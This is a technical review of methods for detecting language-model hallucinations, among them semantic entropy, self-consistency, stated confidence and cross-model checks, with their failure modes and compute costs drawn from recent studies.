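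They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations still counted as certain. *HACK* (2025) found a similar range, 9% to 43%, with a wider set of prompts.

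These percentages are best read as the share of errors that a detector would miss at its most accurate setting, on questions chosen because the model knew the answer. They therefore exclude errors on questions the model couldn't answer, and they also exclude learned misconceptions, which Simhi and colleagues set aside for future work. An answer could count as "certain" with a probability well below 100%. For Mistral with the child's preamble, the threshold was a first-token probability of 0.5, which about 20% of the hallucinations exceeded.

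### Why would a model repeat an error?

Repeated sampling can miss a falsehood that recurs in the training text. A model trained on many claims that Napoleon was unusually short may repeat the claim in every answer, and the answers then agree because the claim is common. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes of consistent errors, but they did not test either.

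A model can also repeat a mistake in its reasoning. If every run uses the false premise that a 20% price rise followed by a 20% fall restores the original price, the runs will match in both their reasoning and their wrong total.

In other cases the answers agree but the reasoning conflicts. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives an example from a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The question was in which city the multinational company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four runs answered New York, but one got there through Smith Barney, another through the advertising firm Ogilvy, and the third through Procter & Gamble and a company called "Smith & Nance". New York is a likely guess for the headquarters of almost any large company, so the agreement is weak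 evidence that the model had identified the right company.

Their detector, RACE, first condenses each run's reasoning to its essential steps, then adds up four scores:

- how far the main run's steps contradict the reasoning in the other runs;
- how widely the final answers spread in meaning;
- how poorly the main run's reasoning predicts the other runs' answers;
- what share of the names and other entities in the original reasoning disappears when it is condensed, as a sign of speculation.

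Wang, Su and colleagues report that RACE gave the best overall results on four question sets, ahead of semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. RACE weights its scores equally for convenience, since the answer score can exceed 1 while the contradiction score cannot. To avoid false alarms, a detector should penalise only reasoning that conflicts, because different correct lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. RACE looks for contradictions, but it could still flag a right answer if a run contains a false step that doesn't affect its answer.

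The training that turns a raw model into a chatbot can narrow its range of answers. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B before and after this training on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The model's samples all had the same meaning on 1.0% of the questions before training and 28.5% after. The figure was much lower for other trained models, at 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tulu 3. In a test of successive training stages on one model, most of the narrowing came from preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Sampling at a higher temperature helped only a little. In a small test at a temperature of 1.5, the trained Qwen model's samples still all had the same meaning on 38% of the questions.

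The size of this effect is uncertain. Liu grouped answers by the pairs of adjacent characters they share, so "born in 1912" and "born in 1921" would count as the same answer. Liu also gives conflicting figures for answers of up to 200 tokens, 33.5% in one place and 8% in another (on fewer questions). Narrowing harms detection only if it makes wrong answers as uniform as right ones. Simhi and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. Before instruction tuning, about 20% of Mistral's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and afterwards about 20% had one of at least 0.9.

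### Right answers that look doubtful

The simplest false alarms occur when a question has several right answers. Asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, a model might answer "Royalists" five times and "Parliamentarians" five times. All ten answers are right, but the semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as if the model had given one right answer five times and one wrong answer five times. With N equally likely right answers, the entropy tends towards log N, so a model that knows more of them looks less certain.

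For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 questions in three versions each. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any of several, and the third omits a detail needed to answer it. For the third version, they counted a response as right only if the model asked for clarification. They tested 16 methods of estimating uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, and measured how much accuracy improved as they discarded the least certain answers. A score of 0 means a method did no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means it did as well as discarding every error first.

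| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Ambiguous questions can also cause false alarms. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" A model might name Real Madrid in one run and the Boston Celtics in another, and each is right for some championship. But repeated sampling can also miss ambiguity. The models in Goloburda and colleagues' test almost never asked for clarification and often answered the same reading consistently, so the ambiguous questions looked less uncertain than ordinary errors. *From Answers to Interpretations* therefore proposes measuring ambiguity from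 the possible readings of the question, without generating any answers.

A detector can allow for ambiguity if it is given information about whether a question is ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding this information improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure tested. But some of the paper's detectors need training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear.

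Answers at different levels of detail can also look like disagreement. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". The first implies the second, but not the reverse, so the two-way entailment test puts them in separate groups although both may be true. Accepting entailment in one direction would fix this example but would also merge "born in July" with both "3 July" and "15 July", which contradict each other.

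Sometimes the program that groups the answers makes a mistake, such as separating "She finished second" from "She was the runner-up". Longer answers give it more chances to make one. With Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of the answers and the number of groups. Harder questions might also draw longer answers, so the correlation doesn't prove that the extra groups are mistakes. If every answer to every question ends up in its own group, the count version of semantic entropy gives all the questions the same score and can't rank them.

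High temperature produces false alarms by giving unlikely answers more weight. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the right one-word answer with probability 0.9 and each of two wrong words with probability 0.05. At temperature 1.5, the probability of the right answer falls to 0.77, so typically two of ten samples disagree with it instead of one, although the model itself is the same. Tong and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.8 and worse ones at more extreme settings.

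### Languages with little training text

Models make more errors in languages that are rare in their training data. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested whether detectors also get worse in those languages. They asked four Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters roughly 7,400 factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and roughly 5,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects in the same languages except Urdu. Llama 70B correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali.

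One study compared semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT's word-count version and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the less common languages, but the drop in the detectors' AUROC was often several times smaller, and sometimes AUROC rose. The classifier did better than both sampling methods, but when trained only on English it did poorly in other languages and needed labelled examples in the target language to recover.

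Even when AUROC is steady across languages, users can face more undetected errors in the languages where the model is wrong more often. Suppose a detector catches 70% of errors in both English and Bengali. If the model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong in English and 600 wrong in Bengali, the detector misses 60 errors in English and 180 in Bengali. The measured AUROCs are also somewhat noisy. The rule for marking answers right or wrong matched human judgment on more than 95% of sampled answers in English and more than 88% in the other languages, and around 10% of sampled translations contained errors.

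### Does stated confidence fail in the same places?

Stated confidence also misses consistent errors, though probably fewer of them. The closest evidence in Tan and colleagues' test is the probability that a model calls its own answer true, which had an AUROC of 0.66 on these errors, better than guessing but poor. That probability is read from the model rather than written by it, so written percentages could do better or worse. Either kind of confidence is likely to be high when a model has learned a falsehood, and training stated confidence to match agreement among the model's samples may make it miss the same errors as sampling.

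Stated confidence performs worse on questions with several right answers, and the decline is even larger than for semantic entropy. In Goloburda and colleagues' test, its score fell from 0.611 to 0.262, the largest drop of the 16 methods. This drop isn't inevitable, since a model can be sure that "Royalists" is an acceptable answer while knowing another. Stated confidence still worked well for GPT-4.1, but its performance dropped sharply for Llama 3.3 70B.

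The effect of ambiguous questions on stated confidence varies more from model to model. On average, stated confidence did slightly worse than semantic entropy, but it was the best method for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 14B. This suggests that some models can express doubt about a question even when they answer it the same way each time.

Reading a stated confidence from a single answer involves no comparison between samples, so grouping mistakes, differences in detail and disagreement caused by temperature don't affect it. Datta and colleagues did not test stated confidence, so their results don't show how well it works in Hindi or Bengali.

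### Rephrasing the question

Asking the question in different words can expose an error that depends on the prompt. All the errors that Simhi and colleagues collected depend on the prompt, because they chose questions that the model answered correctly without the preamble. Even swapping one preamble for another would have exposed many of them. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, only 7% to 27% of the confident errors found with either preamble occurred with both. That is more than the 3% to 11% expected by chance, so some confident errors persist across prompts, but most did not.

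A model will usually repeat a misconception however the question is paraphrased, because it associates the falsehood with the subject and not with the wording. Tong and colleagues got modest, uneven gains from paraphrasing. They did not separate consistent errors from the rest, so the gains could have come entirely from errors that ordinary sampling would also have caught.

### Asking a different model

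A second model has a better chance of catching consistent errors because it may not have learned the same falsehoods. If the two models contradict each other on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) argues that existing methods already use nearly all the information in one model's agreement with itself, and that also measuring its agreement with a second model can improve detection.

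Tan and colleagues instead gave the second model the first model's answer, trained a classifier on each model's internal activity, and combined the two scores. The average AUROC on consistent errors rose from 0.81 to 0.86, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when the training and test questions came from different datasets. The method needs labelled answers and access to both models' internal activity, so it won't work with a service that returns only text.

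Some of the gain comes from using a larger model. On Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, that model's own classifier scored 0.825. The classifier on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 by itself and 0.879 when the two were combined. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best combination did not use the first model at all. Someone with access to the larger model might do better to ask it the question instead. But Llama 3.2 3B, which scored only 0.813 by itself, also raised the combined score to 0.845, so a second model can add information without being better than the first.

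Comparing two models' answers fails to catch an error when both models make it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one set of tests, models choosing at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time, but two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The finding about accuracy is more worrying, because a user who wants a reliable second opinion is likely to choose an accurate model.

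Some pairs of models give the same wrong answer much more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ran models five times on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and paired each run of one model with each run of another. Among the pairings in which at least one answer was wrong, the share with the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs of models.

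*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. On six of the questions, all four models were wrong. When GPT-4.1 and Claude shared a wrong answer, both tended to repeat it, with self-consistency averaging about 85% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Claude. Only 12 questions had these shared errors, however, and the overlap was not clearly greater than chance.

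Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all the models got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option, which was marked wrong. For six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. When nearly all models choose the same option and it is marked wrong, the answer key may therefore be faulty, although the models' wrong answers usually vary more than this.

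Suppose that 10% of the answers a model repeats every time are wrong, and that a second model agrees with 90% of the right ones. If it also agrees with 10% of the wrong ones, 1.2% of the answers they share are wrong. If it agrees with half of the wrong ones, 5.8% are. Keeping only the shared answers lowers the error rate in both cases, but by less when the models make more of the same mistakes. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a 2025 survey, describes a method called SAC3 that combines a second model with reworded questions.

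### Checking an external source

A reliable source can contradict an error that every model shares. In the SelfCheckGPT experiment, checking sentences against the opening of a Wikipedia article was better for finding the worst ones than checking them against sampled passages. Many of the flags were still wrong, since an article's opening can't confirm every true detail, and a program has to judge whether the source supports each claim.

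Liu's results show how much that judgment matters. A small entailment model that compared answers to TruthfulQA questions with the reference answers had an AUROC of only 0.58. A real system would have to find its own sources, which could be irrelevant or outdated, or could repeat the same misconception.

Looking up only the doubtful answers would save effort but leave consistent errors unchecked, so to catch them a system also has to look up some answers that seem safe. In another of Liu's tests, on 100 HotpotQA questions, retrieved text raised the match between the model's answers and the reference answers from 0.12 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the model's token-level uncertainty was no better than guessing at predicting which questions would benefit (an AUROC of 0.485). This test didn't use disagreement among samples, but the same problem applies whenever a model confidently repeats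 a falsehood.

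## How many model runs does each method need?

Reading a stated confidence or a hedge takes only one run of the model, because it is part of the answer. Measuring disagreement takes more than one run by definition, and *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) puts the minimum at two answers and the usual number at five or ten. A survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, lists the compute needed as 1× for stated confidence and k× for sampling k answers.

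The claim is closer to the truth for training a model to express its confidence, and for checking whether that confidence is accurate.

| Stage | Stated or worded confidence | Disagreement among K answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None if a prompt is enough; often tens of thousands of runs or more with reinforcement learning | None |
| Checking, per test question | 1 for a stated number; 10 for refusals at ten targets; 21 for hedges compared with 20 new answers | K, plus 1 if the reader's answer is separate |
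| Use, per question | 1, sometimes plus a call to obtain or interpret the confidence | K, plus 1 if the reader's answer is separate |

Stated confidence can require an extra call if the confidence is requested separately or expressed in words. Valentin and colleagues requested it in a short second call, which contained the question and the answer and allowed only a number in reply. A person can read a hedge such as "probably" directly, but a program that acts on hedges has to turn them into numbers, usually by calling another model.

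With reasoning models, the extra call can take as much compute as the answer. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, a judge read the model's entire reasoning before giving a confidence, and could generate up to 60,000 tokens of its own. The best judges ranked answers about as well as the confidence the model stated with its answer, so the extra call added little.

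The same paper averages stated confidence over several runs, counting only the runs that gave the most common answer. If three of five runs answer 3 July, with confidences of 90%, 80% and 70%, the result is 80%. With averaging, stated confidence needs as many runs as sampling does, but averaging is optional.

### Runs spent on training and checking

The reward 2pv − p² can be computed from one answer, its stated confidence and a mark, but reinforcement learning needs many such rewards. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions, so one pass through them takes at least 20,000 runs. Many training algorithms sample several answers to each question and compare their rewards. With eight answers per question, one pass would take 160,000 runs.

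The developer pays this cost once, whereas whoever samples answers pays for every question. Five extra runs per question add up to 160,000 runs after 32,000 questions. A popular chatbot would soon pass that number, but a researcher with 500 questions never would. (The comparison slightly favours training, which also has to update the model's weights.)

Checking calibration takes many questions, even if the model answers each one only once. Suppose a model is right on exactly 70% of the questions where it states 70% confidence. In a sample of 100 such answers, the share that are right will usually fall between about 61% and 79%. Halving that margin takes 400 answers, and doing so at ten levels of confidence takes 4,000. That means 4,000 runs for stated confidence, which needs only one run per question. Checking whether 60% agreement among ten answers means a 60% chance of being right, and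 likewise for the other levels, takes 40,000 runs because each question must be answered ten times.

Research on repeated sampling therefore takes a lot of compute. For its main results, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* used about 13,600 questions and drew ten answers to each question from each of three models, for a total of roughly 408,000 runs. The researchers chose mid-sized models partly to make this much sampling feasible, so the behaviour of the largest reasoning models is less certain.

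### What K answers cost

Semantic entropy takes K generations and then two-way comparisons to group the answers:

entailment checks ≤ 2 × K(K − 1)/2 = K(K − 1)

The maximum number of checks is 20 for five answers, 90 for ten, and 380 for twenty. Doubling the number of answers doubles the generations but more than quadruples that maximum.

The maximum applies only when all the answers differ, because the program compares each new answer with just one member of each existing group. If all ten answers agree, it makes nine comparisons, or 18 checks. If the answers arrive as six of 3 July, then three of 15 June, then one of 1 January, it makes 12 comparisons, or 24 checks.

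The computation needed for a check depends on which model makes it. Kuhn and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they say compares two answers much faster than the main model generates a single token. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5, where each check needs a prompt containing the question and both answers. If each answer has 25 tokens and each prompt has 120, ten answers take 250 tokens of output, while 90 checks take 10,800 tokens of input. Services usually charge less for input than for output, but the checks could still cost more than the answers.

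Some detectors don't compare every pair of answers. SelfCheckGPT compares only the original text with each new one, so by Valentin and colleagues' count it needs one check per sentence for each new passage. Checking an eight-sentence passage against 20 new passages therefore takes 160 checks. Another detector they tested, from the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, uses a single prompt containing all the new answers to check whether the original agrees with them. Both detectors measure how well the new answers support the one the reader saw, but not how much the new answers disagree with one another.

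### Compute, money and waiting time

Ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one, but they needn't take ten times as long. If they run in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest run and the comparisons, though the amount of computation and the bill are the same as if they ran one after another.

Some services also store their processing of a prompt and charge less when the same prompt comes again. This lowers the cost of the input but not of the output. Suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and a stored input token costs a tenth as much. These are the costs, in units of one input token:

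| Task | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs with a stored prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-token document, 200-token answer | 11,000 | 110,000 | 29,000 |
| 100-token question, 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer | 50,100 | 501,000 | 500,190 |

Storing the prompt cuts the cost of questions about a long document by nearly three quarters, but it saves almost nothing when a reasoning model works on a short question, because each new sample is another full chain of reasoning. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* sets a limit of 60,000 tokens per sample, so ten samples could take 600,000 tokens to decide whether to flag one multiple-choice answer. The paper also suggests that a reasoning model may already compare several candidate answers within one long chain of reasoning. If so, a single run might reveal uncertainty that would take several runs of an ordinary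 model to detect.

Long answers require many model runs because they contain many claims. In Farquhar and colleagues' test on biographies, each claim needed 18 new answers to questions about it. The 150 claims in 21 biographies therefore took 2,700 answers, or about 129 per biography. Grouping the four answers to each question takes up to 12 checks, so a biography could also need more than 500 checks. Each new answer was only a few words long and so took little compute. Still, a model can state its confidence in each claim during the original run by adding a few words.

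### Repeating an agent's task

An agent is a system in which a language model takes actions, such as editing files or sending messages, and chooses each step based on what has happened so far. Lin and colleagues note that one can resample either a single decision or the whole task, and that the computation required grows with the number of steps. Sampling every decision ten times in a 50-step task takes 500 model calls. Running the whole task ten times takes about as many, and the agent also uses its tools in all ten runs.

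Repeating a task may also repeat its effects. If an agent's task is to book a flight, running it ten times could book ten flights. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be. Earlier runs can also change what later ones find. If one run moves a file and the next reports that the file is missing, the two disagree for a reason unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

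One solution is to run each repetition in a separate copy of the environment, though nobody can copy a live market or another person's inbox. Another is to sample only the next action several times and compare the versions before carrying any of them out. For example, an agent can safely write ten drafts of an email before sending one. Comparing actions is harder than comparing factual answers, because two different actions may be equally good ways to continue.

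An agent can state its confidence at every step with little extra computation. Combining those numbers into a confidence for the whole task is harder. If each of 50 steps had a 99% chance of going right, and errors were independent, multiplying the chances would give the task a 61% chance of success. But each step builds on earlier ones, so errors are not independent and multiplying can give a misleading result. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number.

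### What a few samples can miss

If a model gives one answer with probability p, the chance that K samples all give that answer is pᴷ. When p is 0.9, the chance is 0.59 for five samples and 0.35 for ten. A 95% chance of seeing a different answer requires 29 samples.

Five matching answers are therefore weak evidence that the model is nearly certain. They occur 95% of the time when p is 0.99, and still 59% of the time when it is 0.9. Small samples are much better at detecting answers that the model rarely gives. If the model gives the original answer only 10% of the time, five new samples will almost certainly include a different one.

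With two samples, self-consistency can only be 50% or 100%. If a model is evenly split between two dates, two samples will match half the time, giving the question the highest possible score. Five samples will all match only about 6% of the time.

Semantic entropy has a similar problem. If a model gives one meaning 90% of the time and another 10%, the true entropy is 0.33 nats. The count version averages only 0.22 when computed from five answers, mainly because the rarer meaning often doesn't appear among them.

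### Estimating entropy from fewer answers

Ciosek and colleagues at Spotify correct for meanings that the sample may have missed. Their estimator averages the entropies of all the distributions over meanings that could have produced the observed answers, weighting each by how plausible it is. Suppose exactly two meanings are possible, and every split of probability between them is equally likely before sampling. The estimated entropy is then 0.35 nats after five identical answers and 0.25 after ten, while the count version gives zero in both cases.

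In practice, nobody knows how many different meanings the answers to a question could have. Ciosek and colleagues therefore use a separate set of questions to estimate how often there are two, three or more, and average over these possibilities too.

The estimator also uses the probability of each sampled text, which requires access to token probabilities. If the model writes "3 July" with probability 0.8, the meaning must have a probability of at least 0.8, because other phrasings can only add to it. The estimator discards every distribution over meanings that breaks this rule, so even a single answer can be informative. If that answer has probability 0.95 and only one other meaning is possible, the entropy cannot exceed 0.20 nats. The rule should help less with long answers, because each phrasing has a very low probability.

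The estimator also gives a variance, which measures how uncertain the entropy estimate still is. The program draws another answer until the variance falls below a set level, so harder questions get more answers. (The paper prints this stopping rule with the inequality reversed.)

Ciosek and colleagues tested the estimator on three models and four datasets. On average it needed 41% fewer answers than the method in *Nature* to reach the same AUROC, which would reduce ten answers to about six. The abstract in the journal's listing gives a larger reduction, 47%. However, the estimator first needs the separate set, which for each model and dataset consisted of 200 questions with 100 answers each, or 20,000 runs. At four fewer runs per question, it would take about 5,000 questions to make up for those runs, although a smaller set might have been enough.

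A later paper, *Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses a similar estimator and stopping rule but estimates the likely number of meanings from the first answer, so it needs no separate set. Its method also deliberately seeks alternative answers by replacing an important word in an existing answer with one of the model's three next most likely choices and having the model continue from there. In "He was born on 3 July", it might replace "July" with "June". Such answers would otherwise be overrepresented, so the method weights each by the probability the model gave the replacement word.

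Sun and colleagues report that their method needs about half as many samples as existing ones when the budget is small. In a test with an average of two answers per question, generating the same number of answers for every question lowered the AUROC from 0.855 to 0.798, while using ordinary sampling instead of word replacements lowered it to 0.823. Deciding when to stop therefore seems to matter more than the word replacements. They did not compare their method with that of Ciosek and colleagues, so it isn't clear how much it improves on that method.

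Their way of marking questions may also favour disagreement-based methods. They drew three answers to each question and counted the question as a hallucination if any answer was wrong. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time would fail this test about half the time. The test therefore partly measures whether answers vary, which disagreement-based methods also measure.

The number of runs saved depends on the questions. With an average of five answers per question, many questions about a supplied text needed only one or two, while most SimpleQA questions used nearly the maximum number allowed. Both methods also lose much of the speed of parallel runs, because the answers so far must be checked before another is drawn. Drawing answers in small batches would recover some of that speed.

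### Sampling only the doubtful answers

Valentin and colleagues choose which scores to combine under a fixed compute budget. They measure the computation each score needs, for example by counting generations, and find the combination that works best on labelled examples without exceeding the budget. Ten candidate scores give only about a thousand combinations. The researchers report that combinations needing little computation could match or beat single scores needing much more. Their formula adds up the computation for each chosen score, which overstates the total when two scores can use the same sampled answers.

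A simpler scheme uses stated confidence to decide which questions to run again. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions once each and states its confidence in each answer. Adding five runs for only the 200 least confident answers brings the total to 2,000 runs, compared with 6,000 if every question gets five more. The other 800 answers can go to readers immediately, and the extra runs can be done in parallel.

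The scheme works only if the stated confidences vary enough to pick out the doubtful answers. If the model writes "95%" after almost every answer, the choice of 200 is nearly arbitrary. The scheme also never rechecks errors that the model states with high confidence. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and 110 of those are among the 200 answers with the lowest stated confidence. Even if the extra runs caught all 110, the other 140 would reach the reader without a warning.

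Rechecking a random 50 of the remaining 800 answers would take another 250 runs. This would roughly estimate how many confident answers change when the model answers again, but not how many are wrong every time.

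## Which method separates right from wrong answers better?

For recent reasoning models, the confidence stated with a single answer separates right from wrong about as well as agreement among two to five answers, and averaging the two scores works better than either alone. The main evidence is *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, in which Maksym Del and colleagues at the University of Tartu compared the methods on the same questions and models. Broader benchmarks often rank agreement above stated confidence, but mostly for models that don't reason at length, and some of these benchmarks have flaws that affect the ranking.

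### Three reasoning models on 17 tasks

Del and colleagues tested three open models on 17 tasks. The models were gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Three of the tasks were in mathematics, eight in other sciences (including health and economics), and six in what they call the humanities (including law, business and psychology). Most of the questions are multiple choice, so a program can check exactly whether two answers match.

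Each model answered every question ten times and stated a confidence each time. To estimate what a user would get from K runs, the researchers repeatedly drew K of the ten at random, took the most common answer, and scored it. Their combined score gives the two methods equal weight:

combined score = ½ × self-consistency + ½ × mean stated confidence

If four of five answers are 3 July, and those four state an average confidence of 90%, the combined score is 85%. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the models and over the tasks in each domain:

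| Method | Runs | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined score | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined score | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

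With equal numbers of runs, stated confidence did better than disagreement in all three domains. It also did better for each model separately, though for the DeepSeek model in the humanities its lead after eight runs was only 0.003.

Many users would instead choose between one run with a stated confidence and eight runs without one. The eight runs separate right from wrong answers better, by 0.081 in mathematics but only 0.017 in the other sciences and 0.028 in the humanities. The extra runs also improve the answer itself. In mathematics, the most common of eight answers was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a single answer.

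### Does agreement overtake stated confidence?

Del and colleagues conclude that self-consistency does not overtake stated confidence within eight runs. This is true of the domain averages, but self-consistency was ahead on four of the 17 tasks:

| Task | Questions | Stated confidence, 8 runs | Self-consistency, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1,101 | 0.594 | 0.668 |
| AIME | 60 | 0.817 | 0.900 |
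| Physics | 1,299 | 0.786 | 0.794 |
| Engineering | 969 | 0.830 | 0.835 |

Law is the clearest exception. Self-consistency led for all three models, and agreement between two answers (0.614) did better than the average of eight stated confidences. Neither method did well, and stated confidence was not much better than guessing.

The lead on AIME is weaker evidence because the models made so few errors. By majority vote, gpt-oss-20b got about 98% of the 60 problems right, so its AUROC depends on where a single wrong answer ranks. The DeepSeek model got about 15 wrong, the most of the three, and its stated confidence ranked answers better than agreement did (AUROC 0.952 compared with 0.897).

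Those 60 AIME problems also count for a third of the mathematics average. Replacing one stated confidence with the combined score from two runs raised that average by 0.129, compared with 0.064 in each of the other domains. Without AIME, the gain in mathematics is 0.079. The finding that the two scores combine especially well in mathematics therefore depends largely on a very small test.

Self-consistency might still match stated confidence after more runs. Between five runs and eight, it gained 0.033 in mathematics, 0.023 in the other sciences and 0.020 in the humanities, while stated confidence gained 0.017, 0.004 and 0.003. After eight runs, stated confidence led by only 0.020, 0.028 and 0.013. But few people would pay for a dozen or more long chains of reasoning per question, so if self-consistency did pull ahead that late, it would matter mostly to researchers.

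The small leads in physics and engineering may not recur with other questions. The paper's error margins come from resampling the same ten runs, so they don't include how much the results might vary with a different set of questions.

### Why the two scores add up

Two answers give a self-consistency of only 50% or 100%, so many right and wrong answers tie, and stated confidence can break the ties.

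In an invented example, a model's two answers match on 90% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. If we pair a right answer with a wrong one at random, only the right answer has a match in 45% of pairs, so self-consistency ranks those pairs correctly. Only the wrong answer has a match in 5%, and the other 50% are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.70. If stated confidence breaks the ties and ranks 75% of them correctly, the AUROC rises to 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.825. These two results are close to the 0.706 and 0.842 measured in mathematics.

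The equal-weight score works nearly this way. A mismatch takes 25 points off the combined score, and only a stated confidence 50 points higher could make up for it. If most stated confidences differ by less than that, agreement sorts the questions into two groups and stated confidence orders the questions within each group. This may be why the AUROC stayed nearly the same when Del and colleagues tried the full range of weights, except when one of the two scores had almost no weight.

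With more runs, self-consistency has more possible values, so there are fewer ties. The rank correlation between the two scores also rose with the number of runs, though it was lower in mathematics than elsewhere. Del and colleagues interpret this increase as the two converging on a shared notion of uncertainty. Part of it may instead come from reduced noise, since scores from only two runs are noisy, which lowers the measured correlation.

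Combining the two scores helps less as the number of runs grows, mainly in mathematics. There the combined score's AUROC lead over stated confidence from the same number of runs fell from 0.108 with two runs to 0.070 with eight. The lead fell from 0.044 to 0.037 in the other sciences and hardly changed in the humanities (0.045 and 0.044). Going from two runs to eight raised the combined score's own AUROC by only 0.042 in mathematics and about 0.02 elsewhere. Del and colleagues therefore recommend using the combined score with two runs, which seems sensible when each run is a long chain of reasoning.

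### How to ask for the confidence

Del and colleagues compared six ways of getting a confidence score from the same models on a smaller selection of tasks. In three, the model gave a score with its answer, after a plain request, a request to check its reasoning first, or a request to reflect on how certain it was. In the other three, the score came from a second pass over the full reasoning, with plain instructions, instructions to check the steps, or instructions to look for hedging language.

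| Method | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Check the reasoning first | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Reflect on certainty | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Judge, plain instructions | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Judge, checking the steps | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Judge, looking for hedges | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

The judge that looked for hedges did worst in every domain. A model may write "maybe" about a step it then checks and confirms, so a hedge during the reasoning needn't mean the final answer is doubtful. The result is less informative about hedges in a finished answer, which the model writes for a reader after settling on a conclusion.

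The main experiment used the request to reflect on certainty, which did worst of the three in mathematics, so a plain request might have given stated confidence a larger lead there. The researchers also used only prompting, and training can improve the ranking further.

The models tested had only 8 to 30 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The results also cover confidence stated as a number, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how well hedging in a paragraph would separate right from wrong answers. They measure how well confidence ranks answers, but not whether it is calibrated.

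### Older models and longer reasoning

Stated confidence did worse than disagreement among answers in tests of earlier models. Xiong and colleagues' *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024) showed that models were systematically overconfident when asked for a number, especially on harder questions, according to Hiremath and Hiremath's *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026). An overconfident model can still give its right answers higher scores than its wrong ones, but scores of 90% or 95% on nearly everything do little to separate them. In the *Nature* study, which used models from 2023, semantic entropy did clearly better than the model's own verdict on its answer.

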